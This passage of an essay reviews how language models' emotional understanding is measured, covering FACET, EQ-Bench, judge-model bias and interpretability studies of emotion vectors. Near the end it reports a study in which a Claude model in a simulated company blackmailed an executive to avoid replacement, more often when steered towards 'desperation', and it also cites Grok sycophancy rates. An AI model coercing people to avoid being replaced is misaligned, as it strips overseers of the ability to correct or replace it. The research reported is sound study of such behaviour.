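The item about Eve illustrates the complaint. It leaves out how long she has known the neighbour, what was irritating about him, and whether she will now be the only person left on her floor. Test-takers have to fill in these details from what is normal in their own society. A reader from a place where people depend on their neighbours for childcare, loans and help in illness may think of Eve's loss before her relief.

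Mortillaro and Schlegel, who developed one such test, the GECo, and worked on the 2025 study of models, accept part of this criticism. In *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement* (2023), they criticise many emotional intelligence tests for relying on experts without saying what theory of emotion the experts should use. It can be hard to decide who is an expert, and experts disagree. They also warn that emotion words may not mean quite the same thing in different languages. On the video test that Hendel and Brysbaert used, for example, English, French and German speakers differ in how often they correctly identify sadness, despair and anger, possibly because the cultures express these emotions differently or because the words have slightly different meanings.

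They regard appraisal theory as the best basis for a test of understanding emotions, and suggest asking about the appraisals directly. For example, a test could ask whether Eve expected the move, whether it helped or hindered something she cared about, whether she thinks someone is responsible, and whether she can cope with it. A test-taker who answers "relief" out of habit would then have to show what makes it relief. The test writers would still decide which appraisals are correct, and a model could learn typical appraisals from text just as it learns typical emotion words. But the answers about each story would reveal more than a single emotion word does.

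A proposal by Susan Hellwig and colleagues, which Mortillaro and Schlegel also discuss, deals more directly with missing context. The test-taker first learns how a particular person reacts to various events, then predicts their reaction to a new one. Suppose the test-taker reads that Eve slept badly when the flat upstairs was empty, missed the noise of a previous neighbour, and once cancelled a holiday because her street was too quiet. If the irritating neighbour then moves away, "relief" is no longer the obvious answer. This format has a definite answer key without assuming that everyone reacts alike, and it comes closer to the inference claim because the answer depends on the individual. It assumes, however, that people react fairly consistently.

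Mortillaro and Schlegel conclude that constructionism, in its strict form, seems incompatible with standardised testing. If researchers followed Gendron and Barrett and studied emotion perception only between people who adjust to each other, every conversation would be different, so there would be no common set of questions for comparing people.

Adding context also makes scores harder to interpret. In a long conversation, a model may fail because it misread a feeling, forgot an earlier remark, or understood both but replied badly, and a single score would not distinguish these failures. Some psychologists want to keep tests free of context for a similar reason, to isolate basic skills such as telling two mixed emotions apart. Short stories can be useful tests of emotion concepts, but the scores don't measure how well a model will understand a particular user.

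### FACET, a test written for models

FACET, the benchmark by Lv and colleagues, adopts some of these ideas. It has more varied situations than the older tests, includes conversations, and comes in Chinese and English. Psychologists revised 228 example items. Claude Sonnet 4, which is also one of the nine models tested, used them to generate more than 800 candidates, and the psychologists selected and corrected the final 480.

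Three of its tasks ask which emotion a person is expressing, hiding or about to feel. The model must choose from a list of 62 emotions and match the experts' label exactly. In one item, a newcomer to a big city tries hard to fit in with colleagues, then notices them fall silent about their weekend plans. The experts' label is "loneliness". The newcomer might well also feel "dejection", "desolation" and "inferiority", which are on the list, but a model that chooses any of these gets no credit.

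Scores are much lower than on the tests for people because so many of the options are near-synonyms. GPT-5 predicted the expected emotion in 55 per cent of the English stories, while the older ChatGPT-4 scored 72 per cent on the STEU. Guessing gives 20 per cent with five options but less than 2 per cent with 62, and many reasonable answers count as errors when the list is long. The lower score therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 understands emotions less well.

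Other tasks rely on experts' judgement of the best response. In one, a best man has seen the groom behave promiscuously at the bachelor party, and the bride asks him whether he noticed anything unusual. According to the answer key, he should advise her to postpone the wedding if she still has serious doubts, and suggesting that she talk to the groom is wrong. The experts argue that their answer protects her long-term interests without making an accusation that may be mistaken, but plenty of sensible people would suggest talking to the groom. If a model chooses that answer, its choice differs from the experts' but isn't clearly a failure of emotional intelligence.

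In a further task, models rate the risk of suicide on a five-level scale adapted from clinical practice. A definite answer key is useful here because a counsellor needs to know whether someone is having passing thoughts of suicide or has made a plan. The nine models differed more on this task than on the others with fixed answers. In Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 77 per cent right, while GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, got only 34 per cent. Most models tended to overestimate the risk, for instance when a user complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday.

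The results were uneven within models too. In English, Kimi-K2 was the best at choosing socially appropriate responses, with 69 per cent, but the worst at identifying hidden emotions, with 23 per cent. In open-ended dialogue, where Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the replies, GPT-5 came second of nine for helping users to manage their emotions and last for sounding natural. Its replies often moved quickly from sympathy to a list of solutions. A user in distress might find the list useful or feel brushed off, and averaging the two ratings would hide the difference between them.

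All nine models also did worse on hidden emotions in English than in Chinese. The best score was 58 per cent in Chinese and 38 per cent in English. Lv and colleagues interpret such gaps as signs of how culture and training affect the models, but the answer list may explain part of the difference. They chose the 62 emotions for their relevance to Chinese, and some don't fit English well. The list counts "complacency" as a positive emotion and includes "grievance", which in English usually means a complaint rather than a feeling. They checked the translation of the stories by translating them back, but this doesn't show that English speakers would choose the same labels. If a panel of English-speaking psychologists labelled the English stories from scratch, their disagreements with the existing key would show how much of the gap comes from the words on the list.

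## EQ-Bench and scoring by judge models

Grok 4.1's score of 1586 comes from EQ-Bench, a benchmark whose task and scoring method have changed. The first version, from December 2023, asked models what invented characters feel and scored the responses against an answer key. The current versions have no answer key. Models hold conversations, and other language models grade them. Scores from different versions can't be compared.

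### Rating an invented character's feelings

The first version of EQ-Bench has 60 English questions. Each presents a dialogue that GPT-4 wrote, names four emotions, and asks how strongly one character would feel each, from 0 to 10. Paech supplied the reference answers himself, and no group of people took the test for comparison. A model may criticise and revise its first answer. Parks and colleagues like the graded ratings, which are closer to how people think about feelings than single labels are, but they object that GPT-4's dialogues limit the test's realism.

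To score an answer, the program rescales the model's four ratings (*m*) so that they add up to ten, as the reference ratings (*r*) do. It then subtracts the total difference from ten:

score = 10 − (|*m*₁ − *r*₁| + |*m*₂ − *r*₂| + |*m*₃ − *r*₃| + |*m*₄ − *r*₄|)

EvalScope's *EQ-Bench*, a guide to running the test, includes an item in which Robert tells Claudia to be practical for once. The reference answer rates one of the two characters 2 for remorseful, 3 for indifferent, 0 for affectionate and 5 for annoyed. Suppose a model answers 0, 6, 0 and 9. These ratings add up to 15, so they are rescaled to 0, 4, 0 and 6, which add up to 10. The rescaled ratings differ from the reference by 2, 1, 0 and 1, a total of 4. Subtracting that from 10 gives a score of 6 out of 10.

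Rescaling discards the overall intensity of the ratings, which is part of what the question asks for. A model that rated the character's indifference at 2 and annoyance at 3 would also end up with 4 and 6, so the score can't distinguish mild irritation from fury. The second version, which has 171 questions, penalizes small differences from the reference less. Its data include a key on the full scale, which for the same item is remorseful 0, indifferent 6, affectionate 0 and annoyed 7.

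The two keys differ on remorse even after rescaling, because one rates it 2 and the other 0. Rescaling the full-scale key to add up to ten and applying the first formula gives the model's answer a score of 8.8 instead of 6. Nobody can establish which key is right, since the character exists only in a dialogue by GPT-4. Such differences may partly cancel out over many items, and agreement with one careful reader has some value if that reader is typical. Paech also found that scores were highly repeatable, but this only shows that a model does about equally well each time.

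### What the correlation with MMLU can show

Scores on the first version of EQ-Bench correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. If two tests correlated that strongly across people, psychologists would conclude that they measured nearly the same ability, but that conclusion is less secure for language models.

One reason is that differences in size can make scores on unrelated tests correlate, and models differ in size far more than human brains do. Kearns describes an earlier study of 29 models that ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Models also come in families with shared designs and training data, and companies tend to release only those that did well in internal tests. Thirty models therefore provide much less independent evidence than thirty people do.

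Kearns tried to separate language models' ability from their size, using results on 19 reasoning tasks, which include recommending films and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between scores on any two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted what size alone would predict. A conventional analysis found one dominant factor, which explained 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns's own statistical model found two factors of similar weight instead, at 41 and 36 per cent.

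However, size may not be the reason for that split. A version of the analysis that left out size, and only allowed for the way scores level off near 0 and 100 per cent, produced almost the same factors. The model's advantage in predicting scores on unseen tasks was also not statistically significant. The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 is more direct evidence that size inflates correlations, though the effect is moderate.

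Kearns didn't study EQ-Bench, but a rough calculation shows how much of the 0.97 correlation between the two tests model size could explain. If size accounts for a share *v* of the variation in each test, the correlation that remains after removing its effect is (0.97 − *v*) ÷ (1 − *v*). In Kearns's data, size accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the variation in a task. Even at 52 per cent, the remaining correlation would be 0.94. Size would have to account for 97 per cent of the variation in both tests to explain the whole correlation.

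Parameter count alone therefore probably can't explain the 0.97 correlation. Other advantages that raise every score might explain it, such as better training data or more reliable instruction-following. A model that can't produce four ratings in the required format will fail EQ-Bench however well it understands emotions. A stronger test would compare models of similar size and training to see whether some read characters' emotions much better than their general knowledge would predict.

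### Role-plays without an answer key

EQ-Bench 3, from 2025, has no reference answers. In most of its scenarios, the model role-plays someone in a family quarrel, a troubled relationship or a tense workplace. Before each reply, it has to write down what it and the other people are thinking and feeling, and afterwards it reviews its own performance. In the remaining scenarios, it analyses a transcript of an interaction between other people. The user's messages are mostly fixed in advance, so they generally don't depend on how the model replies.

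Having Claude Sonnet 3.7 score each transcript on its own costs about $1.50 for a full run but separates the best models poorly. The pairwise comparisons, in which it also decides by how much one transcript is better, cost $10 to $20 and produce the published rating. EQ-Bench lists eight criteria for the comparison:

- demonstrated empathy
- practical use of emotional intelligence
- depth of insight
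- social dexterity
- emotional reasoning
- validating or challenging the user as the scene requires
- fitting the message to its audience and context
- overall emotional intelligence

The leaderboard also shows scores for traits such as warmth, assertiveness and moralising, which don't count towards the rating. Style can still affect the rating indirectly, because a judge model biased towards warm replies could give them higher marks for demonstrated empathy, which does count.

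### From verdicts to a win rate

The rating comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a single number, *R*, and chooses the numbers that best fit all the verdicts. On the ordinary Elo scale, the probability that the judge prefers model A to model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) ÷ 400))

A model rated 40 points above another is expected to win about 56 per cent of the scenarios judged, since 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.56.

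EQ-Bench publishes normalised ratings, so 40 published points may not equal 40 points on the ordinary scale. This makes little difference for a small gap. If 40 published points equalled about 27 ordinary ones, the higher-rated model's expected win rate would be 54 per cent, and if they equalled 60, it would be 59 per cent. The difference is larger for the 380-point gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, where the same two conversions give 81 and 96 per cent. The rating also reflects how decisively the judge preferred a reply, so any conversion into a win rate is approximate.

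Ratings also have margins of error. In a small example run in the EQ-Bench 3 documentation, two models each have a 95 per cent interval of about 35 points either side of their rating. With errors of that size, two ratings would have to differ by about 50 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Models on the full leaderboard may have narrower intervals because they take part in more comparisons. The interval covers only chance variation in the verdicts, so a judge with a consistent bias can still produce a rating with a narrow interval.

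### How xAI used the score

xAI ran EQ-Bench3 itself, using the official code, the prescribed judge and no extra instructions to Grok. It published the result while it was still working with the benchmark's author to get Grok 4.1 onto the leaderboard. In a post that TestingCatalog's *xAI launches Grok 4.1 across Grok and X apps* reproduces, the company wrote that the model has "higher emotional intelligence, empathy, and interpersonal skills", and cited the 1586. The score is evidence that Claude Sonnet 3.7 preferred Grok 4.1's transcripts. The rest of the sentence depends on how good a judge Claude Sonnet 3.7 is.

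xAI's announcement also gives the older Grok's reply to the user who misses their cat. That reply begins by saying how sorry it is and talks about "losing a pet", so both versions assume that the cat has died, and neither asks what happened. The new reply is more than twice as long and much more vivid, with random meows and demands for snacks at 3 a.m. One example can't explain a rating, and this one isn't from the benchmark. But xAI chose it to show the improvement, and the improvement it shows is in the writing. The inference about the user is the same as before.

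The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before it answers scored 1586. The version that answers directly scored 1585, according to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench*. One would expect the extra reasoning to help if the test required a lot of working out what people feel, but it may not have helped because EQ-Bench3 already makes every model write out its thoughts before it replies.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports sycophancy rates of 0.07 for Grok 4, 0.19 for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 and 0.23 for the direct version. The Decoder suggests that the push for emotional intelligence may have made the model more eager to please. That's possible, but the figures can't show that training for warmth caused the increase, because xAI changed many things between the two models and the test uses factual questions without upset users. In one example, a user asks which fourth element sodium bicarbonate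 contains and says they think it's nitrogen, and the test records whether the model agrees.

A model's EQ-Bench3 rating can rise by 380 points while the model becomes more willing to tell users they are right when they are wrong. One of the eight criteria is whether a reply challenges the user when it should, so a good judge ought to notice flattery in the role-plays. But the judge may never have had a chance to see this fault in the test.

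### When nobody has a feeling to be right about

Much of Barrett's case against emotion tests doesn't apply to EQ-Bench 3. The models don't read faces, and they don't have to choose from a short list of emotion words that would make them label concentration as anger. But the question of who decides the right answer still applies. In the first version, Paech assigned a number to how annoyed Robert or Claudia was, which a critic could dispute, whereas EQ-Bench 3 rates replies by which ones the judge model prefers.

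Suppose the message about the cat were a benchmark scenario. One model consoles the user at length over the cat's death, and another says it is sorry and asks what happened. If the judge finds the first reply deeper and more empathetic, that model's rating goes up, and no later discovery can show that the judge was wrong, because the cat is fictional. If a real user had sent the message because a former partner kept the cat, the first reply would have been a mistake, and the user could have said so.

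Defenders of the benchmark can reply that it rates conversational skill and was never meant to test whether a model correctly infers what someone thinks or feels. The documentation supports them. It describes "EQ" as a broad concept, disclaims any absolute definition, and claims to measure only how well a model handles difficult scenes "under a consistent LLM judge". Medical schools use a similar method when they examine students with actors who play patients. The method is accepted because a response can be tactless even when the patient is fictional.

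This seems a good defence of the modest claim that some models handle such scenes with more tact than others, but it doesn't cover everything the benchmark scores. Two of the criteria are emotional reasoning and depth of insight, and models must state what the other characters feel. The judge is therefore also grading how models interpret emotions, with nothing to check those interpretations against.

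Medical exams that use actors also suggest a remedy. An actor's brief may describe a patient who is afraid of cancer but will mention it only if asked. The examiner knows the brief and can mark whether the student found out. A role-play could likewise specify that the cat is alive and living with the user's former partner, and the scoring could penalise a model that never asks. The inference claim could then be checked against an answer key, although a scriptwriter would have supplied the feeling. Prompts fixed in advance can't do this, because the user can't answer the model's question.

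### Whether judge models agree with people

If EQ-Bench 3 measures conversational skill, its judge should agree with people who know what good conversation is. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that judge models can do this. It uses 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. Three experts, a larger group of paid online workers and three language models rated the supporters on 21 questions, such as whether they encouraged the other person to say more.

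Pairs of experts had a median agreement of 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the experts was 0.60, and it was more reliable than the online workers. The comparison slightly favours the model, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of the three experts' ratings, which varies less than one expert's ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge in EQ-Bench 3, was also one of the three models, which all agreed fairly well with one another.

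The experts agreed closely on qualities they could point to in the text. Their median agreement was 0.77 for practical advice, but only 0.29 for whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings. The models' reliability followed the same pattern, so a judge model is probably least reliable on the questions where experts also disagree, and "depth of insight" looks like one of those. Kumar and colleagues also found that on two of their four sets of questions, an expert's ratings of supposedly different qualities rose and fell together. Eight criteria scored by one judge may likewise provide far fewer than eight independent measurements.

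The results are less favourable when judge models compare whole replies. In *MindTailor* (2026), which tests systems for emotional support, three judge models picked the same winner as human experts in 58 to 77 per cent of cases, excluding ties. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The range is wide partly because the researchers tried two ways of converting the experts' five-point ratings into wins and losses.

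A judge model can describe two replies as people do and still prefer the other one. *JudgeProfile* (2026) includes a case in which all seven human raters rated reply A warmer and reply B more direct. None of the 21 language models gave the opposite ratings, though a few reported no difference. But the models preferred A by 15 to 6, while the people preferred B by 4 to 3. The case proves little about judges in general, because the human vote was so close and the text of A was cut off in the dataset. It does show how a preference for warmth could affect a ranking even when the judge describes both replies accurately.

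Deference is a particular concern, given what happened with Grok. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people's ratings of 300 replies with those of a group of judge models. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.60 for how guarded a reply was, but at only 0.14 for how deferential it was. If that holds for other judges, they may miss much of the flattery that people notice, or see flattery where people don't. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each tested model, which is encouraging for leaderboards because they rank averages. But averaging can't remove a bias that affects every reply from the same model.

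RP-Bench, a small community project on role-play, tested several methods of using language models as judges against the votes of 338 people. Across 20 models, the correlations between the judges' rankings and the human ranking ranged from −0.31 to −0.07. With so few models, these correlations are compatible with no relationship, so they don't show that judges prefer what people dislike. The voters were also choosing the role-play they enjoyed, which isn't the same as judging emotional skill, and human votes have their own biases.

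More worryingly, when the project repeated 168 comparisons with the two replies in the opposite order, the judge changed its answer in 64 per cent of them. A judge choosing at random would have changed its answer in about half. Running every comparison in both orders can cancel this order bias, but it also shows that some verdicts have little to do with the replies.

Judges also tend to favour their own text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that later work linked the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, whoever wrote it. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as judge, Claude models and others with a similar style could therefore benefit. In the example run in EQ-Bench 3's documentation, Mistral Medium 3 judged a contest between itself and Mistral Large, and rated itself 146 points higher. It may well have been the better model, but a run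 that it judged itself can't show that.

Judges also have a known bias toward longer replies, which EQ-Bench 3 reduces by cutting transcripts short before comparing them. But replies in emotional conversations often end with a question or an invitation to talk, as Grok's reply about the cat does, and cutting the transcript can remove it.

The choice of judge can also change a ranking. On the leaderboard for Arena-Hard, a test of general chat replies, Gemini 2.5 has a win rate of 79 per cent under one judge and 49 per cent under another, which moves it from second place to eighth. Each win rate has a stated error of less than three points. Lv and colleagues chose their judge more carefully than most. Before choosing one for FACET's open-ended dialogues, they had three psychologists label answers to 75 questions and compared several leading models with the resulting 405 labels. This at least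 tests the judge against expert opinion on the kind of material it will grade.

### Synthetic personas and three judges

EQ-Bench 4 (2026) changes the two features of its predecessor that are most open to criticism. The tested model talks to synthetic personas over 16 turns instead of responding to fixed prompts, and three models judge the results instead of one.

A persona that replies makes the test more like a conversation. If a model assumes the cat is dead, the persona can correct it, and the model has to recover. Sixteen turns can also reveal faults that three turns would not, such as repeating the same sympathetic phrase or forgetting what the user said at the start. This is closer to the mutual adjustment that Gendron and Barrett describe. But a persona's "that helps, thank you" is only more text. Dialogues simulated by language models also tend to contain more empathy than dialogues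 between people, so a persona may be easier to console than a person.

Averaging scores from three judges should be better than using one if the judges make different mistakes. If only one favours long replies, averaging cuts the effect of that bias to a third. But averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all three share, such as favouring warm replies, and their agreement makes the result look more trustworthy than it is. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families followed human ratings better than one large judge did, so the method can work.

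*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) shows how scoring by judge models can mislead. Three judge models and three people rated how comprehensively language models had analysed cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the people. The correlation between each judge's scores and the people's average was between 0.16 and 0.33, and the paper concludes that the judges shared a scoring pattern of their own.

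The low correlations are partly due to disagreement among the human raters. When three raters agree as little as these did, their average is so noisy that even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.5. The judge models may therefore have been better than they appeared, but their agreement with one another couldn't establish that. The same problem would affect the scoring of emotional conversations wherever people disagree about what a good reply is. Agreement among EQ-Bench 4's three judges would be much stronger evidence if the judges also agreed with the person the model was talking to in a real conversation.

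## Inferring feelings or matching words

A benchmark score doesn't show how a model arrived at its reply, whether the score comes from an answer key or from a judge model. To find out, some researchers change one fact in a story and check whether the model's answer changes with it. Others examine and alter the numbers a model computes while it reads.

Suppose Amy, a high school student, has applied to two colleges. If she wants to go to the local state college and gets in, she will be happy. A model that infers feelings should change its answer if the story says she wanted the other college, even though the emotional wording is the same. It should also change its answer if Amy misreads her acceptance letter as a rejection, because her feelings depend on what she believes. If Amy is disappointed that the state college accepted her and the other one didn't, the model should be able to infer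 that she was probably hoping for the other one. Rewording the story without changing these facts shouldn't change the model's answers.

Inference in this sense comes in degrees, since a model might pass with stories about colleges and fail with stories about divorce. The more kinds of change it handles correctly, the less likely it is to be relying on words that often occur together, as the program did when it answered "relief" whenever an irritating neighbour moved away.

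### Stories built from appraisals

Amy's story comes from *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), which builds such changes into its test. Each story combines an outcome with two appraisals, which in Amy's case are which college she wants and whether she thinks she can influence the decision. A language model wrote two versions of the outcome and of each appraisal, so each background story has eight versions (2 × 2 × 2). The emotion in each version follows from appraisal theory. Someone who gets what they want is joyful if they had control over the result and grateful if they didn't. Someone who doesn't get it is frustrated if they had control and disappointed if they didn't.

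The researchers then hid one of the four parts at a time and asked the test-taker to infer it, which gave 32 questions per background story. Half of the 20 background stories used a different pair of appraisals (whether the outcome was safe and whether it was expected). Together, the stories gave 640 questions in text, and another 640 added a picture of a face.

The two versions of Amy's outcome contain exactly the same words, and so do the two versions of her goal. In one outcome, the state college accepts her and the private college rejects her, and in the other it is the reverse. A program that only counted words couldn't tell whether Amy got what she wanted.

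The answer key came from 567 people who took the test. Each question received about 20 responses, and the most common one counted as correct. Theory would have made a poor key for the stories about safety and expectedness, where the theory-based answer matched the majority's choice only 41 per cent of the time. Individual participants matched it 69 per cent of the time.

The models were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced. The table shows some of their results on the text questions.

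| What the test-taker had to infer | Guessing | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, from goal, control and outcome | 25% | 64% | 62% (Claude) |
| Goal | 50% | 86% | 89% (GPT-4) |
| Control | 50% | 73% | 87% (Claude) |
| Outcome, in the safety stories | 50% | 76% | 89% (Claude) |
| Safety | 50% | 70% | 61% (Claude) |

A model can beat people on this measure without understanding feelings better than they do. If 70 out of 100 people choose "grateful" and 30 choose "joyful", the average person scores 70 per cent, but a model that always chooses "grateful" scores 100 per cent. The high scores show that the models were good at predicting the most common answer.

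Even so, the results on goals are good evidence against mere word matching, because the models worked backwards from a feeling to what the person had wanted. Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4's score on these questions from 71 to 89 per cent. But the test makes the task fairly easy. Amy's story states her goal in one sentence and the outcome in another, so a model can do much of the task by checking whether the college she wanted is the one that accepted her. This simple inference might fail when a story leaves the goal unstated.

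The pictures of faces produced a less humanlike result. They generally made the emotion easier to infer, but they lowered Claude's score from 87 to 73 per cent when it had to infer the outcome in the stories about goals and control. The pictures added information without removing any, so a system that combined the clues well should not have done worse.

### Betrayal in different words

*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) uses stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people agree to cooperate, then each secretly decides whether to keep the agreement. The stories are set in a television game show, a business deal or a romantic relationship. They differ in what the two people do, whether the main character thinks the result is fair, and whom the character holds responsible. GPT-4 rephrased each story in three ways, for a total of 432 stories.

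Four models had to choose the character's main emotion from six options. They matched the answer from appraisal theory 52 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Some models seemed to use a shortcut when rating the character's anger. If a story described the character as finding the result unfair, they gave high ratings regardless of what the two people had done.

In the reverse task, the models were told only what the character felt and had to infer what happened. They tended to link anger, disappointment and regret to the same outcome, in which the character cooperated and the other person didn't. They rarely chose the outcome in which both broke the agreement, although that is also a bad result. Yeo and Jaidka conclude that the models relied mostly on quick associations.

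That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Nobody gave the stories to people, and the study by Gandhi and colleagues shows that people may not match theory very well either. Anger is also a reasonable answer for someone who thinks they have been treated unfairly, even if they came out ahead. In most of the statistical tests, the effect of unfairness on the models' ratings depended on the outcome, which suggests that the models combined the two to some extent. Three of the four models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and the fourth was o3-mini. The results do show that a model can get a respectable score while relying heavily on one word such as "unfair".

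### Swapping one person's reasons for another's

Real accounts are messier than these stories. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 descriptions of recent emotional events from the people involved. These people also explained what the events had meant to them, including how much each event mattered, whether it suited their goals, how certain things were, how much control they had and who was responsible. For half of the accounts, five other people read the description and explained what they thought the event had meant to the person.

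Sometimes the two explanations conflicted. A woman might have felt in control of a dispute with her landlord, for example, while an observer assumed she felt helpless. The researchers gave models the same description twice, once with the person's own explanation and once with the observer's. If a model uses the explanations, it should predict a higher rating with the observer's explanation when the observer's rating was higher than the person's, and a lower one when it was lower.

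GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5-9B mostly passed this test. Their ratings correlated moderately to strongly with the human ratings on most of the appraisals. EmoLLaMA, which was specially trained on emotional text, hardly responded to the swap. Llama 3.1-8B and PsyLLM, which was trained on counselling dialogues, were in between. These two had been reasonably good at naming the negative emotions that people reported, but their answers were much less sensitive to the reasons for those emotions. A score for emotion labels therefore doesn't measure how much a model uses what an event meant to the person.

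The swap is less precise than changing one fact about Amy. Two people's explanations differ in many words, some of which may be emotional, so part of the effect could still come from word associations. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't prove a model reasons causally.

Sun and colleagues also had models explain what an event had meant to the person and then use the explanations to predict the person's emotions. This made most models' predictions worse. GPT-5.2's score for labelling negative emotions fell by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also noticed that the models' explanations tended to use exaggerated emotional language. The drop in scores seems to conflict with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning helps, but the tasks differ. Amy's story states what she wants, so the model only has to combine the facts. In a real account, the model often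 has to guess the person's reasons, and a wrong guess probably carries over into its prediction.

### Changing appraisals inside a model

As a language model reads, each layer turns the text so far into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that correlates with a concept, then strengthen or weaken that pattern. If the model's answer changes as expected, the pattern contributes to the answer.

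*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) uses short descriptions of events, such as "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler". The people who wrote them had reported which of 13 emotions they felt (pride, for the cobbler) and rated their appraisals of the event, such as how pleasant it was and how much someone else had caused it.

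The researchers first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the emotion from the activations at each layer. In ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy levelled off around the middle layers, for example at layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B.

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To check whether the models used it, the researchers copied activations from one story into the processing of another. If the first story was about guilt and the second about joy, the model would often answer "guilt" for the second. Copying the output of the attention units, which gather information from earlier words, worked best in the middle layers. When the models instead had to name the first word of a text, the last layers mattered most, so the middle layers aren't just where these models produce any one-word answer.

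To find the appraisals, Tak and colleagues trained a separate probe to predict each rating from the activations. Each probe provides a direction in the space of activations, such as a direction for pleasantness. Since appraisals overlap, they removed the part of each direction that the other appraisals could account for. Writing *z* for what is left and *x* for the activations at some layer, the intervention is:

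new *x* = *x* + β × *z* ÷ |*z*|

Here |*z*| is the length of *z*, and β sets the strength of the change. A positive β strengthens the appraisal and a negative one weakens it, while the text of the story stays the same.

Interventions at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B changed its answers much as appraisal theory predicts. Strengthening the idea that someone else caused the event produced more "anger", and weakening it produced more "guilt". Increasing pleasantness produced more "joy" and "pride". When the researchers increased pleasantness and reduced other people's responsibility together, the model answered "pride" but no longer "joy". The same interventions had little effect in the last layers, and their effects in the early layers made no psychological sense.

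There is no reason to expect this behaviour from a model that just matches whole stories to emotion words. The result suggests that Llama 3.2 1B has something like separate representations of how pleasant an event was and who caused it, and that both affect its answer. But the researchers removed only the overlap between appraisals, not the overlap between appraisals and emotions. People usually enjoy pleasant events, so the direction for pleasantness may contain some of the direction for joy, and adding it may partly push the model directly towards the word "joy". Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals may merely correlate with the emotions inside the model, or even depend on them.

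They tested the appraisal changes only on Llama 3.2 1B, which is tiny by current standards. Most of their analyses also included only stories for which a model had named the emotion the writer reported. This makes sense for studying how models reach correct answers, but the findings may not apply to their mistakes.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word or any direct synonym. They recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also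 occur in neutral text. They call the resulting direction for each emotion an emotion vector.

Similar emotions have similar vectors, and the vectors' two main dimensions correspond roughly to valence and arousal. This is weak evidence that the model infers feelings, because words alone have that kind of structure. Sofroniew and colleagues expect a simple program for representing word meanings to show a similar structure.

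A message about a painkiller is a better test. The user writes that they feel really great, that they have just taken some Tylenol and all their pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 milligrams in one version and a dangerous 8,000 in the other. Both versions use the same emotional words, all positive. In the early layers, the vector for "terrified" showed no clear difference between the two versions. In later layers it was more active for the dangerous dose, especially just before the reply. By then, the model had combined the number with the effect of taking that much Tylenol.

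This is strong evidence against bare word matching, but the user isn't terrified, since they feel great and don't seem to know they are in danger. The vector seems to reflect how alarming the situation is, or the concern the model is about to express, so we can't read its activity as the model's estimate of the user's feelings. Another experiment comes closer to showing such an estimate. The model read sentences saying that one person felt one emotion and a second person felt another. When a later sentence mentioned one of them again, the model's representation of that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the other's stayed low. The model had kept track of who felt what, but it didn't have to infer the feelings because the text had named them.

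The researchers also added the vectors to the model's activations. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. They also put an earlier version of the model in a simulated company, where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 22 per cent of trials. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that making it more "desperate" and less "calm" raised this to 72 per cent, and that the opposite change reduced it to zero. The vectors therefore affect what the model does as well as which emotion words it uses.

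### Why a representation isn't a feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on these representations. They don't claim that Claude feels anything, and their results wouldn't support that claim, because much the same vectors are active whether the emotion belongs to the user, a character in a story or Claude itself. Similarly, a novelist's idea of jealousy can affect every line a jealous character speaks without the novelist being jealous.

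The vectors also tend to follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no such lasting state in Claude. They note that their methods could have missed one, and that a language model may not need one to behave consistently, because it can look back at earlier text.

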